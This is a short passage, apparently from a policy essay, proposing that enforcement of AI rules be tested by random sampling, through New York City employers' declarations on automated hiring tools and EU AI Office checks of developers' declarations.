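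Enforcement needs to be tested separately. New York City could require 200 randomly chosen employers to state under penalty whether and how they use automated hiring tools, which would show how many should have published an audit. The AI Office could likewise verify a random sample of developers' declarations each year. If it found few errors, relying on declarations would be a sensible way to save money, but if it found many, the EU would have to spend more on inspections before it could expect the strictest duties to protect anyone.
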